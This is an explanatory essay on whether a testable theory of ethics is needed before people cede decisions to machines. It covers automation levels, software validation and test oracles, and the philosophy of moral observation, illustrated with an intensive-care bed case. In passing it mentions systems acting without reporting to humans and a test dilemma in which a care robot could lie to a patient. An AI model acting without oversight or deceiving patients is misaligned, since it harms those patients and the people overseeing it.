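# Whether a scientifically testable theory of ethics is needed before humans can justifiably cede decisions to machines

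## What it means to cede a decision, validate a machine and test a theory

Machine ethics is the study of how machines ought to behave, particularly how computers ought to make choices that affect people. Many of these choices are routine, such as when a cash machine refuses a withdrawal or a flight computer pulls an aircraft out of a dive. Others have obvious moral weight because one person gains and another loses. According to one argument, people may cede these weightier decisions to a machine only after someone has shown that it makes them properly, and no one can show this without a scientifically testable theory of ethics.

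A theory of ethics is a set of general principles for determining which actions are right or wrong, and why. People cede a decision to a machine when they let its choice take effect without a human approving it. For example, a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. A computer system reads both patients' records, forecasts each one's chance of survival with and without the bed, and picks a patient. The hospital has ceded the decision if that patient gets the bed without a human approving the choice.

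### From advice to independent action

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, drew up a scale of ten levels of automation, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it only advises, offering a full set of options, then a shorter list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. From level 7 on it acts without giving the human a chance to object. It always reports what it did at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and reports only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts without reporting, "ignoring the human".

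At the fifth level, a doctor must press a button before the porters move anyone, so the hospital has ceded nothing. At the sixth, the chosen patient goes up in two minutes unless the doctor objects. Ceding begins here, because if the doctor is busy and never sees the screen, the machine's choice takes effect without anyone's approval. But a doctor who reads the screen and lets the clock run seems to have effectively approved the choice, so whether the hospital has ceded the decision at this level can vary from one night to the next. From the seventh level up, the hospital has clearly ceded it.

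Aviation has already moved partway up this scale. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) compares two devices that keep aircraft from hitting the ground. The older one sounds a "pull up!" warning and leaves the rest to the pilot, which puts it at level four. But pilots often perform worse once the alarm sounds, and a mistake then means a crash. The newer device takes control if the pilot does not, which puts it at level seven. The case for the change rested on human performance, the reliability of the automation and the consequences of failure. It didn't need a theory of ethics because everyone agreed that the aircraft should avoid the ground, whereas there is no such agreement about the goal in the intensive-care case.

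A single scale leaves out some detail. Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, later split automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital could automate the analysis completely and still leave the choice to a doctor. It would then have ceded nothing by the definition above, though the doctor's choice would depend heavily on a number that the doctor cannot easily check. Auditors tend to use broader categories. In the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a system with a human "in the loop" cannot finish a task without human confirmation. Ceding starts when the human is instead "on the loop", which means the system normally runs by itself and the human may correct or override it.

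The newest scales concern AI agents, which are software built on one or more AI models that can act in an environment such as a web browser or a computer's file system. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate the levels with one agent and one request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. With the user as operator, the agent suggests search terms and waits. With the user as approver, it picks its own sources and datasets and interrupts only when it needs something such as a password or a signature on something consequential. The observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Because the agent's abilities are the same at every level, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that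 developers can make separately from the agent's capability.

The term "ceding" therefore applies to particular decisions, and only loosely to whole systems. A user at the approver level has ceded hundreds of small choices and kept a few large ones, but may not fully control even those. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention, and note that an agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Where the agent makes that judgment, the user has also ceded the decision about when to ask for approval.

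According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium published in September, most AI agents are not fully autonomous, and no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation. The second claim rests on a 2025 work, which is old for this field. Ceding decisions also requires much less than full autonomy. An agent that plans and works for hours, consulting its user now and then, is not fully autonomous, yet most of its choices take effect without the user seeing them. Companies are already planning for the upper levels of autonomy. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that firms build for internal use, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at each higher level.

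*The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports on a survey of 540 technologists, executives, researchers and activists that the Pew Research Center and Elon University conducted in the summer of 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents were asked whether, by 2035, designers would build smart machines and AI systems so that people could easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Fifty-six percent said no and 44 percent said yes. The respondents were not a random sample, so the split cannot stand for expert opinion in general, and the question concerned what would happen rather than whether it would be justified. Their reasons are more useful than the percentages. Pessimists pointed to owners with little incentive to share control and to users who prefer convenience. Paul Jones, an information scientist, observed that people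 can override a search engine's defaults but almost never do. Optimists expected regulators and customers to demand human control.

### Building the product right and building the right product

If the hospital does mean to cede the decision, it will want some assurance first. Software engineers distinguish two kinds, verification and validation. Boehm (1984), in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, reduced the difference to two questions that textbooks such as *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* still repeat: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation is checking that the system does what it ought to do in real use, which includes checking whether the specification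 was right.

Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, explain why a system can pass verification and still fail validation. Verification compares two descriptions, such as a design with a specification, or a program with a design. Validation compares a description, or the running system, with what people actually need, so it "necessarily involves human judgment" and leaves room for disagreement. They call a system "dependable" if it is consistent with its specification and "useful" if it meets its actual goals. A dependable system may not be useful, because a specification describes one proposed solution, which may not solve the problem, and because people write specifications, which therefore contain mistakes.

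Verification is hard even for simple programs. Pezzè and Young give the example of a program that only adds two whole numbers of 32 binary digits each. It has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and trying them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 580 years. (Their book says 30,000 years because of an arithmetic error.) Testers therefore try only a sample of inputs, which can miss a fault, though they at least know what the correct sum is for each input they try.

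The hospital's specification might be to give the bed to the patient whose chance of survival it would raise more. Verifying the system means giving it pairs of patient records and checking that it picks the patient the specification requires. Validating it means finding out whether the hospital should have adopted that specification. In an ordinary project, the engineers would ask the customer. Here the customer is the hospital, but the people with the most at stake are two patients whose needs conflict. Satisfying one of them, or the hospital's managers, does not settle whether the choice was right.

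### Three branches of ethics

Philosophers distinguish three kinds of inquiry that everyday talk about ethics mixes together. Descriptive ethics records what people value or judge to be right. If a survey found that most doctors would favour the younger of two patients, that finding would be descriptive, and it could be accurate even if the doctors were wrong. Normative ethics concerns what is right or what people ought to do. Metaethics studies what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could know. Frank and Klincewicz, in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, point out that without metaethics it is hard to say what building a machine that makes moral judgments would amount to. If moral claims state facts, a machine can get them wrong as it can get a diagnosis wrong, but if they only express attitudes, calling its judgments "wrong" or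 "validated" must mean something else.

Two families of normative ethical theory recur in work on machines. Consequentialism judges an action by its results. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, which John Stuart Mill did much to develop, tells people to bring about the greatest total well-being. Deontology, associated mainly with Immanuel Kant, judges an action by whether it respects duties and rights, some of which hold even when breaking them would produce a better result. A third tradition, virtue ethics, goes back to Aristotle and starts from the character of a good person. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, observe that designers have mostly passed over virtue ethics because it resists formal rules, whereas deontology resembles a program and utilitarianism resembles a cost–benefit calculation. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, however, describes a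 consequentialist robot as feasible and a deontological one as much harder to conceive.

In a numerical version of the two-patient case, the bed would raise Ana's chance of survival from 20 to 50 percent and Ben's from 10 to 60. Ana came first, and a doctor has promised her the bed. A consequentialist who counts lives saved would choose Ben, because the bed raises his chance by 50 points and Ana's by 30. A deontologist may hold that the hospital must keep the promise to Ana. A consequentialist who counts years of life might also choose Ana if she is 25 and Ben is 80. So a hospital that had settled on consequentialism would still have to choose what to count.

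### What "testable" demands

A failed test casts doubt on different things in science and engineering. In science, a theory is testable if evidence could count against it and others can gather that evidence by repeating the method. The philosopher Karl Popper stressed that a good test checks a risky prediction, one that would probably fail if the theory were false. His favourite example was Einstein's prediction that starlight passing near the sun would bend about twice as much as Newton's physics suggested. Astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse could have found a different amount of bending, which would have counted against Einstein's theory.

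Engineers test a product against a fixed requirement, which counts as testable if somebody can tell whether the product meets it. *Checklist*, a guide for requirements writers, tells them to look for "a clear, unambiguous pass or fail criterion" and a way of applying it, by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test. A requirement that a program handle its input "satisfactorily" fails that check. When a product fails a good test, engineers repair the product and do not usually conclude that the requirement was false.

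The hospital's system would have to meet very different kinds of requirements. One might be that it answers within five seconds, which testers can check with a stopwatch. Another might be that its survival forecasts are accurate. Testers can collect the cases in which it forecast a 70 percent chance of survival with the bed, and see whether about 70 in 100 of the patients who got one lived. Testing forecasts is harder than this suggests because nobody observes how a patient who got the bed would have fared without it, but statisticians know the problem well and each admission adds evidence.

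A third requirement, that the system shall give the bed to the right patient, cannot be checked directly. In such cases, engineers' standard remedy is to check an easier property instead. Pezzè and Young give the example of a rule that every significant term in a document must appear in its glossary. No program can reliably tell which terms are significant, so a person marks them, and a program then checks that each marked term has an entry. Similarly, a hospital committee could decide that "right" means "greatest gain in the chance of survival", and testers could check the gain. But the remedy works only if whatever passes the easier check also has the property that people cared about, and consequentialists and deontologists disagree about whether the greatest gain in survival is enough to make a choice right. The substitution leaves that moral question to the committee, and testers still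 lack a test oracle, which is something that tells them whether a given output is correct.

Génova and colleagues identify the same gap with a different argument. They argue that any machine programmed with ethics must recognise the beings that deserve respect, predict the consequences of its actions, and assign a value to those consequences. The forecasts belong to the second task. They doubt that measurement can help with the third, and ask, "Can dignity be measured with electrodes?" If the committee decides to weigh survival against age, dependants and time spent waiting, the system will need a coefficient for each, and they regard such coefficients as largely arbitrary. That may overstate the problem, since a committee can have reasons for its weights, though no amount of data about the patients will supply those weights.

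### How machine ethics began

Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories around 1940 because, by his own account, he was tired of tales in which robots destroy their makers. He gave his robots three built-in laws: do not harm humans, obey them, and preserve yourself, with each law yielding to the ones before it. Waldrop (1987) started from those laws in *A Question of Responsibility*, an article in *AI Magazine*, and called for a theory and practice of machine ethics. He argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it, so people should think about which values those were. He could imagine programmers arranging a machine's goals in a hierarchy that captured ethical concepts, but he thought the hard part would be saying precisely what those concepts ought to be.

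Researchers responded slowly to the call. A 2004 workshop paper laid out theoretical foundations, mainly utilitarian ones, and a first symposium followed in 2005. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who helped organise this early work, later built systems that derived ethical principles from examples.

In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2006) divided machines into four kinds of ethical agent, and his terms have stuck. He later explained them for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards built into its design, such as a cash machine that checks the balance and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent interprets general principles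 to fit the situation, including when they conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentions and free will, as normal adult humans do. Czyszczoń (2025) has since examined whether the typology is still useful to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

A bed-allocation program with one fixed rule would be an implicit ethical agent, and one that weighed promises against survival would be an explicit ethical agent. The hospital could cede the decision to either, because Moor's categories describe what happens inside the machine, while ceding concerns what people let it do. A cash machine, for example, can turn a customer away without any human approving the refusal and without any ethical reasoning.

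Moor also thought explicit agents could be judged empirically. Observers could compare a robot's decisions with those of people or ask the robot for its justifications. He found the second method more credible because people often disagree about the decisions. A robot whose justifications matched those of good human decision-makers would have shown its competence in that area, even without a complete theory of ethics. A weakness of this approach is its reliance on the judges. Génova and colleagues raise this objection to a related proposal, an ethical version of the Turing test, because its result depends heavily on the judges' moral principles. Moor also did not think competence alone settled whether to cede a decision. A person could reasonably insist on choosing their next meal even if a robot were perfectly able to choose it. He was more willing to cede decisions where people had done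 badly. He wrote that after Hurricane Katrina, a machine might have distributed aid more competently and more fairly than the human relief effort did, which would have required it to decide whom to help first.

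## The argument, premise by premise

Moor's method relies on human judges, but people who want a testable theory of ethics before ceding decisions to machines doubt that judges who disagree with one another can validate anything. The numbered version of their argument below is reconstructed from claims that engineers, computer scientists and philosophers have made separately.

1. People are justified in ceding a decision to a machine only if they have good reason to expect it to behave acceptably.
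2. For a new kind of agent, that reason must come from validation.
3. Validation needs a test oracle that is independent of the machine.
4. For moral decisions, the test oracle must be a theory of ethics.
5. The theory must itself be testable, or the validation is no better founded than the theory.
6. No such theory exists.

Therefore, people are not yet justified in ceding moral decisions to machines.

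The conclusion follows if all six premises are true, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Premise 5 needs a stricter reading than its wording suggests, because a theory can be testable and false. Newton's physics was testable in 1919 and gave the wrong figure for the bending of starlight. "Testable" must therefore mean that the theory has passed tests. The word "yet" is also needed, because the conclusion would no longer follow if someone produced such a theory.

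### Strong and weak forms

In its strong form, the argument covers every moral decision. That seems too broad, because almost any decision can have ethical consequences, even those of Moor's digital watch. The strong form would rule out the device that pulls an aircraft away from the ground, because the lives of everyone on board depend on it. A defender can avoid this result by counting a decision as moral only when people disagree about what it should achieve. This would allow the aircraft device but still bar machines from making decisions about the intensive-care bed.

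Weaker forms of the argument restrict the conclusion to decisions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unprecedented. A bank can correct a cash machine's wrongful refusal the next day, but nobody can reverse the death of a patient who needed a hospital bed and didn't get one. Raymond Perrault, who directed the AI centre at SRI International for almost thirty years, took a view of this kind in the essays that Anderson and Rainie collected. He thought human control mattered more as the risk of error and the potential harm from a bad decision rose, and he could not see life-and-death health decisions ever becoming fully automatic.

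Two other contributors to Anderson and Rainie named different conditions for handing decisions to machines. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, predicted that people would trust algorithms with important decisions only if the algorithms vastly outperformed humans. This is a forecast about trust, and it presupposes some way of scoring performance. Barrett Caldwell, an industrial engineer, would automate key decisions only when the human's goals are clear, such as "keep me safe, don't injure others", and the machine mainly manages low-level functions. The aircraft device passes his test despite its very high stakes, and the bed-allocation program fails.

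The weaker forms loosen premise 1 by making how strong a reason people need depend on what could go wrong. A hospital could let a program decide which of two recovering patients gets the bed by the window, wait for complaints and change the program if there were many. But it could not sensibly learn by trial and error who should get the last intensive-care bed. Someone still has to decide which harms are serious enough to count as high stakes, and that is already a moral judgment. Low-stakes decisions can also add up to a great deal of harm, as when a machine unfairly turns away a million customers.

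### Reasons to expect acceptable behaviour

Some cases strain Premise 1, though it looks hard to deny. If Ana and Ben had identical records and nobody had promised either of them anything, the hospital might toss a coin, even though nobody expects a coin toss to identify the more deserving patient. Nallur notes in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) that after a large accident, involving humans in every decision could slow down rescue and treatment. People might then cede decisions to a program they know little about because a doubtful choice now is better than a good one in three hours.

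A defender can keep the premise by broadening "acceptable" to include a fair procedure in the first case and an improvement on delay in the second. But if "acceptable" only means "better than letting people wait", a hospital could show this by counting survivors, and the later premises would add much less to the argument. Premise 1 would fail completely only if people could reasonably cede a decision with no idea whether the result would be tolerable.

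Premise 2 depends on a difference between machines and people. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a position paper by philosophers and engineers, that societies license people who are in a position to do harm, such as surgeons and drivers, and often require them to pass an examination. A surgeon's examination covers a tiny part of what the surgeon will meet in a career, and examiners can infer the rest partly because they know what people are like. Charisi and colleagues observe that people share more or less the same "hardware" and powers of reasoning and have mainly internal motives for behaving well, while engineers can build machines in many ways and a machine's motivation comes from its design. If a machine passes the same examination, examiners therefore learn less about how it will behave afterwards than they would about a person.

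Neither a good record nor a mathematical proof seems to remove the need for validation. The hospital could run its program for a year with a doctor approving each choice, and then drop the approvals. But someone would have to decide which of the year's choices had been acceptable, which is itself a form of validation. A proof can show that the program meets its specification, but not that the hospital chose the right specification. So premise 2 is fairly secure if "validation" covers any informed check on what the machine does. It would fail if people could trust a new kind of agent on someone's word, or because it resembled an agent they already knew.

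Charisi and colleagues also make much of the engineering case that the argument needs. They hold that confidence in a system requires a specification, verification and validation, and they find it unclear where ethical requirements should come from. However, they suggest letting a regulator, manufacturer or user decide how much assurance is enough, as long as it is clear how far the checks went. They do not conclude that people must wait before ceding decisions to machines.

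### Testing without knowing the answer

Software engineers encountered the problem behind premise 3 long before they worried about ethics. Elaine Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, called a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a way to check whether its output is correct), or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Many programs are non-testable because people write them to find answers they do not already have.

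One of her remedies was to have a second team write another program to the same specification and compare the outputs. Where they differ, at least one program is wrong. This helps catch coding errors, because separate teams tend to make different ones, though they can still share a misunderstanding. It can't catch a mistake in the specification itself. Two teams told to maximise the gain in survival would both write programs that give the bed to Ben, and their agreement would not show that Ben should have it. This is why premise 3 requires an oracle independent of the machine. If the standard comes from the same source as the machine's behaviour, the machine may pass even when its decisions are wrong.

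Testers can also recognise some wrong answers without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a software tester's site that discusses Weyuker's paper, gives the example of a program that calculates cosines. A tester may not know the cosine of 72, but every cosine lies between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong. In the hospital, a program that gives one bed to both patients, or to someone who has already died, is just as clearly wrong.

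Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, extends this idea from single outputs to relations between outputs. The cosine of 72 equals the cosine of −72, so testers can run the program on both numbers and check that the results match without knowing either value. The method can miss errors, because a program that returned 0.5 for every input would pass both this test and the previous one.

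To test the intensive-care program, the testers would submit the two records, note which one the program picks, swap the patients' names and run it again. Everything else, including the doctor's promise, must stay with its original record. If the program first chose the record showing that treatment raises the chance of survival from 10 to 60 percent, it must choose that record again, even though the name on it is now Ana's. A different choice would expose a fault without anyone having to decide who deserves the bed.

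A program that always chose the patient with less to gain would also pass the name test, but a second relation could catch it. Given the original records, this program picks Ana, whose chance rises by 30 points, over Ben, whose chance rises by 50. If the testers then raise Ana's forecast with the bed from 50 to 80 percent and change nothing else, a sensible program that had chosen Ana would choose her again, because she now benefits more. The faulty program switches to Ben because Ana's gain is now 60 points, larger than Ben's.

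The name test rests on the moral assumption that a name is no reason to save someone, and the forecast test on the assumption that a better prospect of survival never counts against a patient. Hardly anyone would object to either, but people would disagree about a relation requiring that adding forty years to a patient's age not change the result. Someone who counts lives saved would accept it, while someone who counts years of life would reject it. Metamorphic testing therefore works only where people agree on the relations. Testers can still find many moral errors this way without a full oracle, so premise 3 is false of those errors. The premise would fail completely only if uncontroversial relations ruled out every choice except one, and nothing so far rules out either keeping the promise to Ana or saving the patient with more to gain.

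### The missing measure

Nallur reviewed the field and found no agreed way to validate an implementation of ethics objectively and no generally accepted test cases. Without an oracle, most researchers used dilemmas, most often the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people on one track unless someone steers it onto another, where it will kill one. Another dilemma involved a healthcare robot that could get a patient to exercise by lying. Designers counted their machine as a success if it resolved the dilemma in a particular way.

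Dilemmas are a problem as tests because they have no agreed answer, so whoever writes the test has to supply one. Nallur expected engineers to keep using them because they need benchmarks and nobody had offered an alternative. Many designers did little testing of any kind. Of the ten implementations Nallur compared, three had a user study, and four had neither a user study nor a simulation.

Six years later, *Ethics Testing* (2026), a paper on finding harms in generative AI systems, still lists the lack of a test oracle as a challenge and adds that traditional measures of software quality don't cover ethics. The nearest established method is fairness testing, which looks for discrimination between groups such as women and men, but an ethical problem can involve more than discrimination.

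Some practising engineers had made the same complaint. *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021) published comments from 602 technologists, executives, researchers and activists who answered a question about the prospects for ethical AI in the summer of 2020. Neil Davies, co-founder of Predictable Network Solutions, wrote that machine learning turns a real-world issue into numbers and bases its decisions entirely on those numbers. Giving the analysis an ethical dimension would require a way to assess the ethical outcome from the numbers, and he added, "I know of no such work." Charlie Kaufman, a security architect at Dell EMC, thought society could perhaps reward ethical behaviour if it were "easy to define or measure".

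These two opinions come from a non-random sample, and both are weaker claims than premise 6. Davies had not come across a measure, and Kaufman thought one would be hard to find. Neither argued that measurement was impossible or that people should cede no decisions until they had a measure. Another respondent, the political scholar Peter Levine, thought AI could incorporate ethical safeguards. He blamed the lack of any reward for building them in, more than any technical obstacle.

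*SEED-SET* (2026) describes something close to what Davies could not find. The method treats an autonomous system, such as one that navigates a drone or distributes electric power, as a black box. Testers run the system in different scenarios and record measurable results such as cost and resilience. The method combines these results with users' value judgments to estimate a function that scores how well the system meets ethical criteria. It assumes that testers know every relevant measurement in advance. If the hospital recorded survival and age but not whether promises were kept, no amount of testing would reveal that the program broke promises.

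### Whether the oracle must be a theory

*SEED-SET* also challenges premise 4, because its oracle is a group of users, not a theory of ethics. Another substitute is the ethical Turing test. As Charisi and colleagues describe it, a machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. Government rules could also serve as the oracle. Charisi and colleagues report that Germany's transport ministry announced a basic policy under which self-driving cars must never classify people by characteristics such as size or age. If a hospital adopted this rule, it would settle the dispute about the forty added years, and testers could quickly check the result.

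None of these substitutes guarantees that the standard is right. Dennis returned to this problem in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), which denies that collecting values from stakeholders is enough to guarantee a correct system. If the hospital's doctors favour younger patients out of habit, a program that learns to match their judgments perfectly will repeat any mistake in them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to build moral machines, suggests using experts in normative ethics, since the majority may be mistaken or self-serving. But experts disagree too, so the hospital would have to choose which expert to follow.

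Charisi and colleagues give a better argument for premise 4. When a machine learns right and wrong from examples, someone must still decide which features of the examples it should use. Some designers hope this method will let them avoid choosing a theory, but a designer who records the consequences of each action and ignores the motives has come close to choosing consequentialism. The same applies to a tester who decides what to score, so any test of moral decisions seems to contain at least part of a theory.

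A hospital may need only part of a theory of ethics, however. The rules for one ward can be much narrower than a full theory, and they need not include an explanation of why they are right. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* contrasts moral machines with thermostats, which have measurable criteria for success, and with programs that label pictures of animals, where there is a fact about which animal the picture shows. Whether there are objective moral values is controversial. Yet the survey warns that the practical significance of this difficulty "should not be exaggerated", and it cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin's suggestion that requirements for one domain are easier to implement and test.

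Much of this disagreement comes from two uses of the word "validation". Charisi and colleagues use it to mean checking whether a system satisfies its users, regulators and other stakeholders. Premise 4 is false in that sense, since a hospital can find out what its regulator and doctors want without a theory of ethics. If validation must instead show that a system does what it ought to do, the premise is much more plausible, because all the doctors could be wrong. Refuting it in this second sense requires showing that people can know which particular choices are right without knowing the general principles that make them right. Most people believe they know that selling the bed to the highest bidder is wrong, though few of them have a theory of ethics.

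In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox would rather avoid the question. They complain that most papers on machine ethics only argue about which school of ethics to build in. For machines of roughly human ability or above, they propose a science of safety engineering. They want these machines to be stable and safe, preferably with a mathematical proof, and not to deliberate about what is right. In effect, they hold premise 2 to a very high standard and discard premise 4.

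Specifying what the proof should prove raises the moral question again. Yampolskiy and Fox want machines to maximise what humans value, but they describe human values as a complex and inconsistent mixture. A proof needs a precisely stated target, so someone would have to resolve the inconsistencies first. A safety requirement also does little to settle who should get the intensive-care bed, because whichever patient the program picks, the other goes without.

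### What tests the theory

Premise 5 raises the awkward question of what a theory of ethics could be tested against. Suppose a philosopher offers a theory on which Ben should get the bed. To test it, people need something to compare this verdict with. They could use a second theory, but that would need its own test, and so would any theory used to test it. They could use their own judgments about patients, but that would be circular if the theory was supposed to correct those judgments. Or they could stop at something they accept without testing, but then it is fair to ask why they did not accept the original theory the same way.

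Scientists face the same regress and accept it. The 1919 test of Einstein's prediction relied on telescopes, photographic plates and assumptions about optics, any of which could have been faulty. Astronomers could check them separately, for instance by photographing the same stars at night, when the sun was elsewhere in the sky. Each check had its own assumptions, but a single error was unlikely to spoil all of them in the same way. Software testers face a similar problem. *DevelopSense* holds that all oracles are fallible, so a passing test cannot prove that a program is correct. If premise 5 required a test that is beyond doubt, we could not test even a program that adds two numbers.

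On a more modest reading, the premise requires only a stopping point that could count against the theory and does not simply repeat it. In ethics, the usual candidates are what philosophers call considered judgments. Charisi and colleagues describe these as common-sense agreements about particular cases, such as that murder is bad except in exceptional circumstances. A theory that recommended routine murder would fail this test. This leaves open whether such judgments can test a theory of ethics the way observations test a scientific theory.

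If they can, premise 4 is doubtful, because judgments firm enough to test a theory are also firm enough to test a machine. The hospital could skip the theory and test the program on a few hundred cases where everyone agrees on the answer, such as one where Ben will certainly recover without the bed and Ana will certainly die without it.

A defender can answer that a theory applies to cases beyond those that support it. Some patients will be unlike any in the collection, and the testers will need general principles to say what the program should do with them. That is a good reason to want a theory, and it fits the weak form of the argument that covers only novel decisions. But the theory would then matter most where there is no agreed judgment to test it against. Physicists also extend their theories beyond what they have observed, but they can test those extensions with later observations,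 such as those made during an eclipse.

Premise 5 could also fail if argument alone could give people confidence in a theory of ethics. Mathematicians accept theorems because of proofs, without running experiments, and nobody thinks this makes arithmetic badly founded. Ethics might resemble mathematics in this respect. The long disagreement between consequentialists and deontologists suggests that moral arguments do not settle matters as proofs do, but it does not show that they never could.

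### Whether such a theory exists

The usual evidence for premise 6 is that people disagree. Nallur found no consensus on which ethical theory suits any particular domain. Yampolskiy and Fox go further and say that no single code of abstract principles could ever satisfy humanity as a whole. Sarita Schoenebeck, a professor of information who answered the 2020 survey, saw little evidence that researchers could agree on what ethical AI looks like.

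Disagreement is weaker evidence for premise 6 than it may seem, because people can reject a theory that has passed every test or agree on one that nobody could test. The premise concerns whether a theory has stood up to evidence, not how many people accept it. To refute it, someone would have to state a theory precise enough to decide between Ana and Ben, say in advance what finding would count against the theory, and let other people look for that finding.

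## Whether moral claims can be tested against observation

Two old arguments in philosophy suggest that observation cannot test a theory of ethics. Observers record what happens, and it is hard to see how such a record could count against a claim about what people should do.

### What Hume and Moore ruled out

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume observed that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take him to mean that purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion. Sturgeon's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Naturalism in Hume's Treatise* (2001) argues that readers have widely misunderstood the passage, but the logical claim does not depend on what Hume meant. An essay in Boston Review illustrates the claim with a dropped stone. Someone who says the stone ought to land in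 three seconds is only predicting when it will land, and the stone breaks no obligation if it takes four.

The patients' records show that the bed would raise Ben's chance of survival by more than Ana's. To conclude from this that Ben should have the bed, we have to assume that the hospital ought to favour the patient with more to gain, which is the claim in dispute.

Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" means that moral claims cannot be deduced from observations alone, but scientists seldom deduce their theories from observations either. Astronomers accepted Einstein's theory of gravity because it explained photographs of stars better than Newton's did, not because the photographs entailed it. If a moral theory could also gain support by explaining what people observe, Hume's gap would not prevent this.

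G. E. Moore used his open question argument of 1903 to challenge definitions of goodness. Suppose someone defines goodness as whatever is most conducive to human welfare, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*. People can apparently still sensibly ask whether a policy that does most for human welfare is good, whereas it would be silly to ask whether a good policy is good. Moore concluded that goodness could not be this or any other natural property. By the same reasoning, a doctor can agree that Ben has more to gain and still ask whether he ought to get the bed.

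The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whose book *The Nature of Morality* (1977) opens with the chapter *Ethics and observation*, replied that the same argument would prove that water is not H₂O. Someone who knows no chemistry can wonder whether water is H₂O, even though it is. Sturgeon (2006), in *Ethical naturalism*, traces the mistake to Moore's assumption that two terms can refer to one property only if they have the same meaning. So the open question argument rules out, at most, the claim that a moral word means the same as some factual description. Harman added that even then, Moore's followers must show that the question stays open for every such description. Some people deny that it does, such as the neuroscientist Sam Harris in the case of well-being.

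The hospital committee that equated "right" with the greatest gain in survival could reply that it was only giving the word a new meaning. Harman thought such redefinitions were intelligible but saw a risk of cheating, because people may switch between the new sense and the old one. The committee would be switching senses if it tested whether the program achieved the greatest gain in survival and then told Ana's family that the bed had gone to the patient who deserved it.

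### The proton and the cat

Harman begins his more influential argument by granting that moral principles can, in a sense, be tested and fail. Take the principle that it is always better to have five people alive and one dead than the reverse. Six accident victims reach an emergency room, and the doctor can save either the worst injured or the other five. Saving the five seems right, which supports the principle. But suppose that five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man with the right tissue type is in the hospital for routine tests. The principle implies that the doctor should kill him for his organs, and it fails the test because nearly everyone finds that abhorrent.

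A thought experiment, though, compares a moral principle only with feelings about an imagined case, not with the world. Physicists use thought experiments too, but they can also test their principles by observation. Harman therefore asked whether people can observe that something is wrong. In a sense they can. Someone who turns a corner and sees children pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire doesn't need to work out that this is wrong. The reaction depends on the onlooker's moral outlook, but Harman did not think this disqualified it as an observation, because all observation depends on some theory. Seeing that a cat is burning, for example, requires the concepts of a cat and of fire.

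He thought the difference lay in what explains the reaction. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber (a sealed box in which passing particles leave visible tracks) and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of that thought includes a real proton, which caused the trail. If the physicist's training and expectations explained the thought equally well without a proton, the observation would not be evidence for one. To explain the onlooker's thought that the children are doing wrong, people need to mention the children, the gasoline, the cat and the onlooker's moral sensibility, which presumably comes from upbringing. They don't seem to need to assume also that the act really is wrong.

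"Observation" has two senses in Harman's argument. It can mean what the onlooker observed (that the act is wrong) or the event of the onlooker thinking so. A principle against causing needless suffering may explain why the act is wrong, but it does not explain why anyone had the thought. In physics, the theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail explains the physicist's thought. Harman wrote that in ethics, the wrongness of the act does not appear to explain the onlooker's thought.

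He considered two ways to solve this problem. First, the wrongness of burning the cat might explain why the children do it, but their belief that it is wrong would explain the act just as well. Second, ethics might resemble mathematics, since nobody has ever been in causal contact with the number 12. However, physicists use arithmetic to explain what they observe, which indirectly supports arithmetic, and they never need a purely moral assumption in the same way.

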